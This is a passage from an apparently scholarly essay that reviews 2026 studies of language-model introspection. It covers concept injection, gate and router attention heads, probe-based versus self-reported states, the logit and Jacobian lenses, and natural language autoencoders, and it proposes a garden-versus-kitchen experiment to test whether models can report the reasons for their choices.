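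Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, used a task that didn't need another model to grade free-form replies. The model saw ten labelled words and had to say which one the researchers had tampered with by adding a concept vector, or answer "none". The researchers took its answer from the probabilities for its first token. Across six ways of labelling the words, three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters picked the right word 44% to 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. They were less cautious than Claude, however, and picked a word in 11% to 37% of trials where no vector had been added.

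Zou and colleagues traced these answers to two small groups of attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one position in the text to another. "Gate" heads influence whether the model reports any tampering, and "router" heads in a later layer help select the word it names. The researchers combined the gate heads' output from a run with an injection at one word with the router heads' output from a run with an injection at another. The model named the router heads' word about 38% to 40% of the time and the gate heads' word 3% to 5%. When the researchers restored the gate heads to their normal output, the model tended to answer "none", even when the router heads carried the injection's location.

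They see this as indirect evidence for Lindsey's fourth condition, because the injection isn't simply translated into an answer. They also doubt that a generic anomaly detector explains the reports, since random vectors of the same size produced no more reports than no vector at all. Even if one did, they think detecting an anomaly can be the first stage of introspection.

The comparison with random vectors isn't quite fair, because Zou and colleagues screened a large vocabulary for the 300 concepts that the models located best but didn't screen the random vectors. Their result does show that the size of a disturbance isn't enough on its own to trigger detection. But a detector could respond only to certain kinds of disturbance and still not identify what it detects. In two of the three models, the best place to inject was right after the first layer. A disturbance so close to the input may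 be more like a garbled word than a strange thought, although swapping one ordinary word for another rarely triggered a correct report.

Neither study settles whether the models represent their states as their own. Singh and colleagues suggest it would help to show that the mechanism responds to other kinds of abnormal processing and that the rest of the network uses its output, for example to give a more cautious answer. It should also be possible to separate the abnormality from the cue that normally accompanies it. If a mechanism that seems to detect tampering might only be responding to large activations, experimenters could produce large activations without tampering and see whether it still responds.

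### Signals that don't reach the answer

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found no evidence that eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters could detect changes to their own computation. He altered their activations, attention heads or other components while they worked on ordinary benchmark questions, then asked them whether their computation had changed. In 11,216 paired trials, their reports separated real alterations from sham ones with an AUROC of about 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance.

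The method could have detected a real ability. A model fine-tuned for the task identified all 100 alterations and all 100 shams, including alterations in directions that weren't in its training. The information was also present in the ordinary models, although their answers didn't reflect it. Probes on the activations of two of them detected the alterations with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy.

Differences in method may explain why this seems to contradict the results on locating a tampered word, which came from models of similar size. Zou and colleagues had chosen the concepts, layers and strengths that worked best and had told the models exactly what to look for, whereas Ferrara asked a much more general question. A strong tendency to answer "no" could also hide a weak signal. In Ferrara's study, Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes-or-no answer every time but was less confident in it when he had altered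 something (AUROC 0.647).

Martorell and Bianchi (2026) found in *Don't Ask* that asking models for a number instead of a yes or no also has problems. They trained probes for four states in eight models, including happiness and interest, and validated the probes by steering. Each model then had 100 conversations of ten turns. After every turn, they asked the model to rate one of these states from 0 to 9 in a separate copy of the conversation.

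Asking the model for a rating shifted the probe's score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the same point in a conversation that continued without the question. The ratings were more closely related to the score after the question than before it. In the cases with a clear positive relation, the later score explained 13.6% of the variation in ratings, and the earlier one only 2.0%. The ratings also weren't specific to the state being rated, since they were most strongly related to the probe for that state in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state.

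Asking about the length of the last response shifted the probe readings just as far as asking about happiness, so I doubt that the happiness question changed the models' moods in any interesting sense. Both questions required a single-digit answer, and preparing to print a digit may shift the activations in many directions at once. Whatever the explanation, the rating is a poor guide to the model's state before the question, because the ratings mostly didn't reflect the activations from that point, even though the model could have drawn on them.

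Asking a model why it recommended a flat could have a similar effect. The question may put the model in a state suited to explaining flats, and its explanation could then be based on that later state and provide little evidence about the earlier choice.

### Reading what a model doesn't write

Researchers can also try to read a model's activations without asking it anything. The simplest way is to compare them with the vector for a known concept. Lindsey told models to think about aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence. Their activations resembled the aquarium vector more than when he told them not to think about aquariums, though the resemblance was above its normal level in both cases. This method only works if the researcher already knows which concept to look for.

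The logit lens treats a middle layer's activations as if they came from the last layer, to see which words they favour. Lederman and Mahowald applied it to trials where Qwen and Llama denied noticing an injection. In the middle layers, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but later layers reversed this.

A weakness of the logit lens is that it skips whatever the remaining layers would have done. The Jacobian lens, from a July 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues called *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, is named after a table of derivatives. If $h$ is an activation and $y$ is something the network computes later, the Jacobian $J = \partial y / \partial h$ says how much each number in $y$ changes when a number in $h$ changes slightly:

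$\Delta y \approx J \, \Delta h$

A lens based on this can take the later layers into account and estimate which words an activation pushes the model toward, even if the model never writes them. Zou and colleagues cite the paper for its account of which representations a model can put into words. The approximation is reliable only for small changes. A push toward "garden" might mean that the garden affected the model's choice of flat, or just that the model is about to mention it.

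Natural language autoencoders produce whole phrases. Šekrst and Geld explain how this method works, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2026. It uses two adapted copies of the model under study. The first, called the verbalizer, receives an activation in the place where a word would normally go, and writes a description of a few short fragments. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training rewards the pair for getting close, and researchers measure their success by the fraction of variance explained:

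$\text{FVE} = 1 - \dfrac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$

Here $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no improvement on always guessing the average. The versions for three Claude models scored about 0.6 to 0.8. The verbalizer could score well without writing readable English, so the developers first trained it on summaries that Claude had written of the preceding text, then penalised it for drifting from that style.

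Šekrst and Geld object that a description can be good enough to reconstruct an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. The philosopher Keith Donnellan made a similar point. If you ask a friend who the man drinking a martini is, she may know whom you mean even if his glass contains water. Similarly, a verbalizer might describe an activation as "choosing the station flat for the short commute". If such activations often occur near text about commutes, the reconstructor can reconstruct the activation from this phrase even if the order of the listings produced the choice. The verbalizer is itself a language model, so its descriptions may have the same high false-alarm rate as a model's account of itself.

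Anthropic's researchers check the descriptions in other ways. In one case, a model was writing a rhyming couplet and, according to the description at the line break, planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed activations from both versions, and steered the model with the difference. It ended the line with "mouse" about half the time, which is good evidence that the activation affected the rhyme. More elaborate descriptions are harder to check. If a model is described as believing it is being tested, steering can show that the state affects the model's behavior, but Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing only that the prompt looks artificial could have the same effects.

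### From an injected concept to a reason

The injection experiments show that what a model says about itself need not come from the text alone, which answers one general objection to reports of deliberation. A model's statement that the commute mattered could in principle be based on its activations.

However, an injected concept stands out because it is unrelated to the context. When a user who works in town asks which flat to rent, thoughts about the commute are expected. A mechanism that detects anomalies would not flag them, so it could not identify which consideration affected the model's choice.

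Even a model that could report every concept it was representing might not be able to identify which ones had affected its recommendation. Experimenters could test this by having a model compare two flats that have identical kitchens but only one of which has a garden. They would inject the concept "garden" in some copies of the conversation and "kitchen" in others. Suppose injecting "garden" makes the model more likely to recommend the flat with the garden, while injecting "kitchen" has no effect on its choice. The experimenters would then stop injecting, take only the copies in which the model recommended that flat in the same words, and ask it why.

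If a model reports whatever it was thinking about, it should mention gardens more often than usual after the first injection and kitchens more often than usual after the second. If it can tell what influenced its choice, only the mentions of gardens should increase. If it can detect an injection but not identify its content, as was usually the case with Qwen, neither should change much, because the model would give whatever reason best suited the flat.
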